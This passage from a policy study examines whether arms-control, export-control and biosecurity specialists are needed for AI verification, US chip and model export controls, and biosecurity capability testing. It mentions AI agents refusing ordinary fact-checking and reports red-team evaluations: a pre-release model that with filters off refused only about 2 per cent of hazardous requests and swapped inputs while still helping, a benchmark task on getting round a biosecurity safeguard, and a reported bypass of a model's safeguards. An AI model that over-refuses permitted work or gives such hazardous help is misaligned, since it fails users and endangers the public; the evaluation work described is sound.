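The chance of catching a violation through random checks also depends on what counts as one record. Harack and colleagues consider a developer who splits a large training run into a thousand small jobs to avoid a rule that applies only to large ones. If the data centre ran 100,000 jobs in that period, those thousand would be 1 per cent of the total, and 300 random checks would probably include at least one. But if the developer could disguise the whole run as a single legitimate job, 300 checks would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. Inspectors would therefore have to examine every large job and sample the small ones.

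Recognising a false AI record is much harder than recognising a false fuel rod. An inspector can weigh a rod, read its serial number and measure its radiation. An AI record describes a finished computation, so the inspector may have to run part of it again to check the record. This requires the model, data and code, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Even if the record is accurate, the rerun may not match it exactly, because the same model can give slightly different results from one run to the next. A dishonest developer might also prepare code and data that pass a partial rerun. Theft is harder to detect too, because someone can copy a model and take the copy away without leaving anything missing from the data centre, whereas a stolen rod leaves a gap.

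Monitoring the hardware does not fully solve this. Harack and colleagues warn that even with substantial data on how chips are being used, it is very difficult to tell reliably what kind of work the chips are doing, whether or not anyone is trying to hide it. An IAEA statistician could design a sample of records to check on the first day, but would need a machine learning engineer to judge whether each record was accurate.

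### Baker's nuclear case study

Baker looked at three types of nuclear agreement. In nonproliferation treaties, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the IAEA checks their nuclear material. In arms limitation treaties, Washington and Moscow capped their missiles, bombers or warheads and checked each other, at first by satellite and later also through on-site inspections. Test ban treaties rely mainly on sensors that can detect a nuclear explosion from far away.

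The strongest widely used system of each type has no known major failure. That is encouraging, but only a few attempts at serious cheating are known, and any undiscovered violation would be missing from the record. Weaker, earlier systems did fail, as when the IAEA's missed undeclared facilities.

Baker then asked whether states could verify rules on training AI models with thousands of specialised chips, using mechanisms built into the chips. He concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones that states had managed in nuclear arms control. For instance, a data centre's location may be sensitive, but the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Rough calculations put the direct cost of inspections at or below what states already accept for nuclear material.

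He asked for two preparations. One is an affordable, tamper-resistant way for inspectors to check AI hardware without exposing the user's secrets. The other is an initial verification system, even an incomplete one, with the legal authority and precedents to expand quickly if governments want more. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspections began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before the more important long-range ones.

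The first preparation is mainly a job for chip designers and security engineers. The second is closer to what arms control specialists do, since it means deciding what inspectors may see, whom they report to and what happens when a state refuses. Baker's optimism depends on both, so his study does not show that experienced inspectors could verify an AI treaty today.

### Later studies and who wrote them

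Harack and colleagues came to a similar view two years later in their report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. One possible scheme combines monitoring hardware inside data centres with a separate facility that both sides have inspected and trust, where they could run tests without revealing secrets. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons, because weapons move around and armed forces do not want foreigners to examine them.

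Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of checks, each meant to provide largely independent evidence. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use outside devices that record network traffic or measurements such as power use. The other three are the whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence described above. They outlined a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but warned that states could probably get around the three technical layers until engineers had made substantial progress. Their study is a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed.

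Krawec took a more practical approach and mapped 24 of the IAEA's tools to AI. She discusses three in detail, and the most feasible is a database, which needs no treaty. The IAEA's database holds news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activity, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting and sorting what the software collects. A research group could build the same thing for AI. Voluntary reporting by companies came second, and the hardware list came last. Krawec used to work for the IAEA and now runs a consultancy specialising in open-source and satellite analysis, according to FAS's *Christina Krawec* profile.

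Few of her fellow authors seem to share her background. The table covers four broad studies and counts authors known to have worked at an organisation concerned with arms control or nonproliferation.

| Study | Authors | Known arms control background | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 2 | 0 | Both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation |
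| Baker and colleagues | 5 | 0 | Three at RAND, one at a university, one at an AI evaluation institute |
| Harack and colleagues | 27 | 2 | One at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, one at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) |
| Krawec | 1 | 1 | Formerly at the IAEA |

Two people appear on more than one study, so the table covers 33 individuals. Three of them, about 9 per cent, have a known arms control background. That count could be too low, because an affiliation shows only where somebody worked when the study came out, so a former arms control official now at RAND or a university would not be counted. It could also be too high, because the SIPRI author belongs to the institute's AI programme and may never have worked on treaties.

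AI verification research has drawn on arms control expertise even though few of its authors come from that field. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts. For his earlier study, Baker relied mainly on a nonproliferation textbook, treaty texts, reports on the IAEA's record and a chief negotiator's account of the talks. Much of the nuclear field's knowledge could therefore reach AI researchers without anybody changing jobs. Books convey less well how a host government behaves when it does not want inspectors to open a door, but AI researchers have so far had little need for that knowledge.

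### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Some critics think this approach is a mistake. A state cannot build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, which are both scarce, and AI has no comparable ingredient. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn base their argument on this difference in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They accept that advanced chips come closest, because very few companies can make them. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. A trained model is software, which people can copy indefinitely, and the companies that own it have commercial reasons to spread it widely.

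Measurement is an even bigger obstacle to reusing inspectors' skills. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes the IAEA's strength to its inspectors' ability to count or measure things such as centrifuges and isotope proportions, and finds no equivalent way to measure what an AI model can do. An agency could count every chip in a country correctly and still not know whether a laboratory had built a dangerous model. It might even do harm by certifying that all was well. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) rejected the nuclear model within months of ChatGPT's release.

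Horowitz and Kahn argue that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from better models, such as the bodies that set standards for aviation, medicines and telecommunications. If such critics are right, hiring inspectors would waste money and move scarce specialists from arms control to a field that has little use for them.

Harack and colleagues found that states could eventually verify rules on data-centre computing, even if algorithms improve quickly and developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Such verification works less well once a model has leaked or its owner has published it, because inspectors cannot seal every copy of a file as they can seal a container of plutonium.

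Hatz (2025) defends the comparison on different grounds in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many uses of the comparison do not depend on the two technologies being alike. The nuclear case gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between states, examples of policies that failed, and evidence that governments once took ambitious proposals seriously. This is a good reason for people in AI governance to study nuclear history, but a weaker reason to recruit nuclear specialists, because a policy researcher can learn which treaties failed by reading about them.

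Jones thinks arms control specialists' experience of building norms and designing institutions would help even if the technical methods had to be new. This claim is hard to test, and he is speaking up for his own profession, but the history of inspections gives it some support. Under the START I treaty, the host country escorted the inspectors, controlled their travel and could supply some of their equipment, while the inspectors could test that equipment for sabotage. Negotiators had to work out those rules line by line so that each side could check the other's compliance without seeing too much.

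Chinese inspectors who entered an American data centre under an AI treaty might learn commercial or state secrets. Negotiators failed to solve a similar problem for the Biological Weapons Convention. It has no verification system, partly because inspectors would have had to collect information about civilian biotechnology that might include trade secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects new tools to make checks possible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. That would make the bargaining easier, but the two sides would still have to agree on who builds the tools and who may examine how they work. People who have negotiated inspection rules before would be valuable in those talks.

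Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at an American national laboratory, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks in the past but is not ready for military AI. Their main reason is the lack of measurements that experts on every side would accept. Research into the inner workings of AI models might one day provide some, but it is not mature enough yet. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role, working with arms control diplomats.

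An example from arms control shows how the work might be divided. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from the outside. Experts developed a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. The diplomats had a precise question, and the physicists knew what to measure to answer it. With AI, the diplomats could probably still supply the question, but AI researchers would have to find out whether any measurement could answer it.

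Fujimoto and Benz also concede that it may be too early for AI arms control, because countries are still deciding what they want from the technology. In the meantime, they favour confidence-building measures. Under these measures, which need diplomats more than inspectors, states share information voluntarily instead of accepting limits.

The objection is therefore strongest against an IAEA-style agency that certifies whether models are safe. It is weaker against a treaty that limits large-scale computing, because inspectors would at least have chips and buildings to examine. Shaw and colleagues accept that AI is a poor fit for the kind of treaty that covers things states can define, limit and monitor. They instead propose that weapons experts work with AI companies and governments on restraint before the technology has spread. This would use the experts' judgement about weapons and their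 diplomatic contacts, but very little of an inspector's training.

### Is there a demand for verification?

Diplomatic demand for inspectors' skills is still mostly potential. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. If it ever leads to negotiations over limits, each government will need people who can identify what the other could hide. But governments can talk for years without agreeing on anything to verify, and the announcement is not evidence that either has hired a verification specialist.

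The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 calls for action, but it is not evidence that arms control experts are being recruited. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* links the letter to verification technology and says this technology would let the two countries slow automated AI development without trusting each other. Amodo makes hardware for this kind of monitoring, so it would gain from government spending on such hardware.

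Established arms control forums have shown less interest. According to Shaw and colleagues, negotiators at the 2026 review conference of the Nonproliferation Treaty deleted every reference to AI from the draft final document, then failed to agree on the document. Several leading AI companies and states have endorsed the James Martin Center's Asilomar process, but it is a series of conferences, and endorsing it does not commit them to inspections.

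Current demand is for research, and much of it comes through fellowships. Krawec wrote her study on an AI safety fellowship. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, supported the work on measuring a chip's electric current, and Amodo supplied the chip and sensors. A former inspector could join such projects, though probably only temporarily, and would be competing with young engineers who already know how the chips work.

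## Did AI chip and model controls need export-control specialists?

AI policy needed export-control specialists even without a treaty. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and each version of those controls has depended on people who can classify products, vet buyers and trace shipments. Later rules also needed people who understand how companies train AI models and rent out computing power. The evidence for this need is the rules and lawyers' readings of them.

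BIS, which runs the controls, has lost about a fifth of its staff. That figure is based on counts, but the explanations for the departures come mostly from anonymous interviews. The new employers of three senior people who left are publicly known, and none is an AI developer.

### One chip, from classification to diversion

Nvidia's H200 is a data-centre chip for training and running AI models. An export-control specialist first classifies it by finding the entry on the US control list that describes it. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists 3A090 and 4A090 as the entries for advanced chips and related equipment.

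Whether a chip belongs there depends on a technical threshold. The US measure is "total processing performance", or TPP: the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation (how many binary digits the numbers have). The H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is

989 × 16 = 15,824.

The threshold is 4,800 TPP, so the H200 scores more than three times the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* cites a TechCrunch calculation that gives nearly the same result: 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or 16,000 TPP each.

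Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from choosing a flattering figure, because a chip that performs twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score for both. But manufacturers can also design chips to fall below a threshold. Nvidia made a weaker chip, the H20, for the Chinese market. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that it is six times less powerful than the H200, which would give it a score of about 2,600. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to predict what engineers will design to stay under it, which takes knowledge of chips and AI as well as experience of how exporters respond to limits.

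Next, a licensing officer looks at the buyer. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send these chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, as Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* explains. The rule covers a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent even if the chips never leave Singapore. The officer needs company records to check ownership, and knowledge of AI is little help.

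If BIS approves the sale, it can attach conditions. The January 2026 Federal Register rule on H200-class chips caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at 50 per cent of the number shipped for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its customers and stop barred companies from using the chips remotely. Tang and Tran doubt that the United States can check compliance with these requirements once the chips are in China, where owners can move them and shell companies can hide the users. The cap looks easier to enforce, because BIS can check it against the supplier's sales figures.

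Specialists also trace diverted chips, which end up somewhere the licence did not allow. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips, and asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that investigators made an on-site check with Singaporean authorities a month later, and that the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Such investigations involve counting chips, as verifying a treaty would, but they also require sales records and evidence that would stand up in court.

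Exporters use only about half of the licences BIS approves, so a licence does not prove that anything was shipped, Matthew Borman said in Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*. Borman ran export administration at BIS as a senior career official and left in 2025. He said BIS now has data on what leaves the United States but still lacks complete data on what leaves other countries. That gap matters because smugglers often ship through a third country. The research organisation Epoch estimated that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That range is so wide that better tracing would be valuable even if the rules never changed.

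### Who supplied the knowledge for each rule

Federal rules do not list their drafters, but two careers give some indication of the expertise behind the first chip controls. Eileen Albanese, a BIS official with long experience of export controls, had a "key role" in developing the AI chip rules, according to a profile by her present employer, a law firm with an interest in promoting her. Chris McGuire, the arms control official who moved into chip controls at the National Security Council, also brought some knowledge of AI.

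The revisions required different combinations of knowledge. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the October 2022 rules to further limit the technology China could obtain for its military. The December 2024 revision, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), covered chip-making equipment and goods made abroad using American technology. Its drafters had to understand chip factories and the reach of US law, but could have managed with little knowledge of AI models.

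The AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025 was much more demanding to draft. It sorted countries into three tiers and, for the first time, controlled the weights of certain AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. Drafting it called for AI researchers to decide which models were powerful enough to control and for BIS to design a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and never enforced it.

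BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) came out a day after the Diffusion Rule and remained in force. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the due diligence rule's customer vetting form, reporting duties, and lists of approved chip designers and packaging companies. This is ordinary export-control work. The due diligence rule's survival does not prove that it was better drafted, since the new administration objected to the Diffusion Rule mainly because it believed that rule would hold back American innovation.

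Political leaders seem to have made the next big decision without the specialists. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, a former official said staff learned from the *New York Times* that the government would allow sales of the H20 and H200. Someone still had to write the licence conditions, and case-by-case review gives licensing officers more work because they can no longer presume refusal.

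The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 may show what can happen when leaders override specialists, but the facts are disputed. The rule extended existing restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List, the US blacklist of foreign buyers. China then restricted exports of rare earth magnets, citing the rule as one reason, and the administration suspended the rule. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that career staff had warned before the rule was issued that it would be difficult to implement, but another person familiar with BIS called this account a misrepresentation. Borman thinks that, in general, imposing controls is relatively easy and foreseeing their consequences, including retaliation, is much harder.

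The most demanding rule came in November 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies based in or owned from China and the other embargoed countries. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading chips across several buildings. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, so someone has to distinguish these from other AI systems. Its drafters needed to know about AI computing, company ownership and export law.

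*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by another law firm, WilmerHale, interprets the unusual wording about authorship as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule. It also shows that expertise exists outside BIS. Treasury staff had relevant experience because the Affiliates Rule was modelled on the 50 per cent ownership test the Treasury already used for sanctions, but BIS still has to process the licences.

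### The order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls beyond chips by telling Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that an American company had reportedly warned officials about a way to bypass safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

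On 26 June the department exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks proactively, among other commitments.

The order raised questions that an export-control lawyer would have recognised at once. US rules cover technology that is required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no code or technology. One of the provisions in the letter concerns military intelligence in named countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other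 things that the department had exceeded its powers.

It is unclear whether BIS's career staff helped draft the letter, so it would be wrong to blame its weaknesses on a shortage of specialists. The department may have known the risks and judged the threat urgent. Cybersecurity testers were the ones who could judge how dangerous the bypass was, so an order like this needs both them and export-control specialists. Two weeks of negotiation with Anthropic may have supplied some of what the first letter lacked.

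Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could later publish a general control, once officials have identified the technical features that worry them. But models have no accepted equivalent of total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in chip controls. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights was the closest attempt to create one, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

The order also gave AI developers a reason to want their own export-control specialists. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. If one of them tests a model for knowledge of chemical weapons, the model's answer could be controlled information.

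Defence contractors and chip makers have long managed this problem with technology control plans, which set out who may see what. The article recommends that AI companies adopt these plans and change them to require logs of prompts and answers. A contractor can log which files an employee opens, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Some employees would still need licences, and each application covers only one person. Chinese nationals might have to stay out of some weapons tests, because the US has a policy of refusing them licences under its arms export rules.

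These are good reasons to employ someone with export-control experience, but they do not show that AI companies have hired many such people. A company could instead buy the advice from a law firm when needed.

### How many people BIS lost

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grew for a decade before it shrank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 403 funded positions in 2013 and 585 in 2024. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last held a bureau-wide planning exercise in 2016, six years before the first AI chip controls. The Commerce Department agreed that BIS needed a plan, then told GAO in December 2025 that it would not respond further.

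On 10 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* described an agency that was losing staff as its workload grew. The full article, which the trade publication Transport Topics carried as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, cites federal personnel data showing that the agency had lost 101 employees, or 19 per cent, since 2024. That implies a drop from about 530 people to about 430.

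GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), published in June, and a letter of 29 July from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) give figures for the whole Commerce Department, so neither confirms this figure, though both appear to. Warren's letter puts the department's loss at "roughly 20%".

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19 per cent (101 people) | Fall in BIS headcount since 2024 | Transport Topics |
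| Nearly a fifth of 218 people | Departures from Export Administration, the BIS unit that writes rules and issues licences | Transport Topics |
| 21 per cent (9,521 people) | Departures from the whole Commerce Department in 2025 | GAO |
| 14 per cent (6,720 people) | Fall in the whole department's headcount in 2025, after new hiring | Calculated from GAO |
| "Roughly 20%" | The whole department's loss, citing GAO | Senate Banking Committee |

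GAO's report gives no separate figure for BIS, so the 19 per cent cannot be checked against it. Warren's figure appears to be GAO's count of departures, which does not account for new hires. The fairest comparison is between the falls in headcount, which were 19 per cent at BIS and 14 per cent across the department, although the periods may differ slightly.

Ten of the 12 most senior posts in Export Administration changed hands after the start of 2025, and nine of the departing senior officials had spent at least a decade at BIS. At least 15 licensing officers also left. Several people told Bloomberg that an office that worked with allies on export controls was empty. In November, former officials told CBS that up to 50 skilled staff had left in 18 months, including the bureau's main expert on chips.

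BIS is also hiring. Its budget rose 23 per cent for 2026, and a person familiar with the agency said it aimed to add 100 staff by July. Most of the new money was for enforcement, so total headcount could recover while the unit that classifies chips and writes the rules remained short of experienced people.

Licensing slowed over the same period. Warren's letter puts the average processing time at 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. Bloomberg's sources said the number of licences processed fell by about 25 per cent in 2025. A person familiar with BIS attributed this partly to a 15 per cent fall in applications and a 43-day government shutdown. Those two causes could explain the whole fall. With 15 per cent fewer applications and 12 per cent fewer days to process them, BIS would handle about 75 per cent of the previous year's total, assuming that licensing stopped completely during the shutdown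 and that the shutdown did not itself reduce applications.

Staff losses are a weaker explanation for the longer waits. Chip companies reported an average of 76 days for licences to allied countries in the first half of 2025, before the shutdown began. BIS had suspended licensing for part of that time. Several people also said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every licence, though a person familiar with BIS denied that tighter control had caused a backlog. Staff losses probably made the delays worse, but the available figures cannot separate their effect from these other causes.

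### Where the leavers went, and why

Kurland joined an advisory firm after almost three decades at BIS. Borman and Albanese both went to the law firm Akin. All three were senior officials, whose moves are the easiest to trace. A licensing engineer's move to an AI company might appear only on LinkedIn.

Kurland and Borman also remained involved in AI policy. Three days after BIS announced the remote-access rule, CSIS published Kurland's analysis, *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026). Borman is a non-resident expert at CSIS and has discussed AI chip controls there. Both had already worked on such controls in government, so they did not change fields to work on AI. BIS lost their full-time help, and companies can now pay for their advice.

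Politics is the best-documented cause of departures. CBS reports that the department let Albanese go soon after the administration changed, and a former employee said officials had "essentially" fired her and Borman. Others said they were frustrated with leaders who blocked their work, but the person familiar with BIS said many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked.

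Buyouts and retirements probably account for some of the rest. Across the 11 agencies GAO examined, about 79 per cent of departures in 2025 were voluntary, 18 per cent were involuntary, and 3 per cent were transfers to another agency. The voluntary group includes people who accepted deferred resignation, which let them stay on paid leave until an agreed date. Some may have accepted because they expected to lose their jobs anyway. These percentages do not cover BIS separately, but GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) found that most federal agencies shrank by more than 10 per cent in 2025, so BIS would very likely have shrunk even if AI companies had hired nobody.

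If BIS had shrunk at the same rate as the Commerce Department, it would have lost about 73 people instead of 101. The difference of 28 is too rough an estimate to attribute to any one cause, and some of the 73 could also have gone to AI employers.

Higher pay in industry is a plausible reason for some of the moves, and the pay gap predates the AI boom. Borman said BIS struggled to hire and keep people partly because they could earn more in the private sector, and that it recruited by offering a sense of mission and early responsibility. AI developers can pay more than the government, but so can law firms and chip manufacturers, which have employed export-control specialists for much longer.

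The timing also suggests that politics explains the departures from BIS better than AI recruitment does. BIS had more funded positions in 2024 than in 2013, although AI developers were already recruiting by 2024. Most of the reported departures came after January 2025. The timing is not conclusive, because AI companies' demand for specialists was rising too.

Warren asked BIS how many employees had left since 20 January 2025 and how many of their posts it had refilled, but not where they went. Even a complete answer would not show how many left for work in AI. To establish that, a researcher would need to find out where the licensing officers and engineers went, and ask whether they had applied for their new jobs before or after deciding to leave.

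## What do biosecurity specialists contribute to AI safety testing?

AI developers and governments rely on capability evaluations to judge how much an AI model could help someone misuse biology, because there is no formula for this like the one export-control officials use to score chips. Biosecurity specialists decide what these evaluations should look for, write many of the questions, run laboratory trials and advise on what the results mean.

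The evidence on specialists' testing work is stronger than the evidence on who changed jobs. It includes published tests with scores for human experts and a randomised trial with 153 participants. It is still a matter of opinion how long AI testing will need the specialists and whether they should work for AI developers, and many of the opinions come from people who do the work.

### From a threat to a safeguard

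A biosecurity specialist starts by defining the misuse that a test should address. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, describes getting information out of a model as one small step on a long pathway. An attacker would still need materials, a working agent and a way to release it. A specialist can judge which of these obstacles have stopped people before and whether a model could help overcome them.

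Testers can learn something from past attempts to develop biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, also tried to develop them. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told 80,000 Hours in early 2026 that such groups had made basic mistakes, and that AI could now help people avoid some of them.

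Next, biosecurity specialists write test questions. These have to reveal a dangerous skill without teaching it, so they tend to cover laboratory methods that legitimate researchers also use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a new AI model, describes one such test, on human pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. A computer scientist could collect biology questions from textbooks but would not know which ones mattered to an attacker.

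Laboratory trials show whether people can use what a model tells them. SecureBio's Jasper Götting said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that a jump in a model's hacking ability is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology typically takes slow and costly experiments. Guerra added that nobody can test the whole pathway to a bioweapon, because that would mean having someone build one. Specialists therefore design harmless tasks that resemble parts of the pathway.

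Biosecurity specialists also help set the capability level at which safeguards apply. Moulange says many developers' frameworks call for stronger safeguards once a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. Companies usually say they cannot rule out that a model has reached this point, rather than claiming to know that it has, so a lot depends on the judgement of whoever interprets the test results.

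Safeguards that are too strict also do harm. Stephen Turner, who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviewed the gap between test scores and estimates of real-world risk. He recounts in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) that he asked AI agents to check his facts, and nearly every model he tried refused because of the subject. Telling a useful refusal from a pointless one takes some knowledge of biologists' everyday work.

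### A review before release

SecureBio's AI group began in response to demand from developers and now works with all the leading developers and the major government AI agencies, according to Ben Mueller, a colleague of Donoughe, the group's former director. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes its review of OpenAI's latest flagship model.

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on 26 October 2026. SecureBio reported its first findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, 18 days after getting access. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

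The team tested versions with full safeguards, a version with the outer filters switched off, and one with no biological safeguards. An unprotected version shows what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. SecureBio tested the model's knowledge, its ability to carry out longer tasks by itself as an agent, and whether it refused hazardous questions while still answering harmless ones. Its virologists also questioned the model by hand.

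The most important finding was that an early version of OpenAI's model, with the outer filters off, refused only about 2 per cent of the requests in a test where earlier models had refused all of them. Sometimes it replaced a dangerous input with a harmless one and went on helping. SecureBio pointed out that the same help could work for a dangerous input, whereas a programmer might have counted the substitution as safe behaviour. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in the test.

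The versions with full safeguards refused throughout, so the fault would have mattered mainly if someone had bypassed the filters or had permission to use the model without them. Even so, the review is unusually direct evidence of what outside specialists can add, because OpenAI changed its model after they reported the fault. The account is SecureBio's own, and OpenAI might have found the fault without help.

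### What the benchmarks measure

SecureBio's best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, 172 of which need an image. The test-taker reads about an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a photograph, and has to work out why. Moulange describes questions with about ten possible answers, perhaps one to five of them correct, and says a test-taker who misses any correct answer gets no mark.

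SecureBio gave each human expert only questions in their claimed areas of expertise, and the experts averaged about 22 per cent. Teams of experts reached about 40 per cent, and OpenAI's best model in early 2025 scored about 45 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on the questions it agreed to answer.

Many biosecurity experts had expected that amateurs would be unable to make biological weapons, even with access to every textbook, because they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists gain in the lab. Moulange thinks the test disproves the claim that AI could never overcome this barrier, though he accepts that no written test covers physical skills such as handling a pipette.

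He also says the experts failed at four out of five things in their own field, which is too harsh because of how the test awards marks. Suppose that a question has ten statements and an expert judges each one correctly 86 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten right is

0.86^10 ≈ 0.22, or about 22 per cent.

On the same assumptions, a model that scores 61 per cent judges each statement correctly about 95 per cent of the time. The expert makes nearly three times as many mistakes as the model but still judges most statements correctly.

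Low expert scores also raise doubts about the answer key. If good virologists often disagree with it, some of their "mistakes" may be differences of opinion. Donoughe himself says that scientists overestimate how much they agree on supposedly uncontroversial topics. Repeated review by other experts makes such disputes less likely but cannot rule them out.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests what models can do rather than what they know. The researchers gave AI agents three tasks that combine molecular biology with programming, and software marked the results. For comparison, they recruited biologists who had at least two years of Python programming and a doctorate or similar experience. The biologists had up to five hours for each task and earned $200 for completing it.

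| Task, in general terms | Biologists' average | Range of AI scores | Models with a reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine DNA design | 33% (12 people) | 70–100% | 8 of 8 |
| Getting round a biosecurity safeguard | 22% (13 people) | 39–78% | 4 of 8 |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 20% (9 people) | 51–100% | 8 of 8 |

Mueller gives the biologists' overall average as 24 per cent, close to the 25 per cent that these figures imply. Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median biologist on every task. For the safeguard task, this claim can only cover the four models with scores, because the other four refused all or nearly all of the requests.

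The biologists would probably have done better with their usual tools. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that for two of the three tasks, an expert would normally use design software or work by hand instead of writing a script, and some of the biologists made programming errors. The result is therefore good evidence that AI agents can do this kind of computer work, but weaker evidence that they are better molecular biologists.

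The team also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. An OpenAI model wrote the code, and a person supplied photographs of the equipment and passed back error messages. The robot assembled the intended DNA in all three attempts. This shows that the code worked outside a simulation, but the procedure was a standard one using a commercial kit, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could run a research project.

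### A laboratory trial with novices

High scores on such tests led many people in AI policy to worry that models would help novices in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with the methods of a medical trial. In summer 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. A random half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the models' usual safety filters, while the others could use only the internet.

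Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The core sequence of three tasks modelled how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. A machine learning team could not have designed this alone, because choosing safe but realistic tasks and defining success in each required biosecurity expertise.

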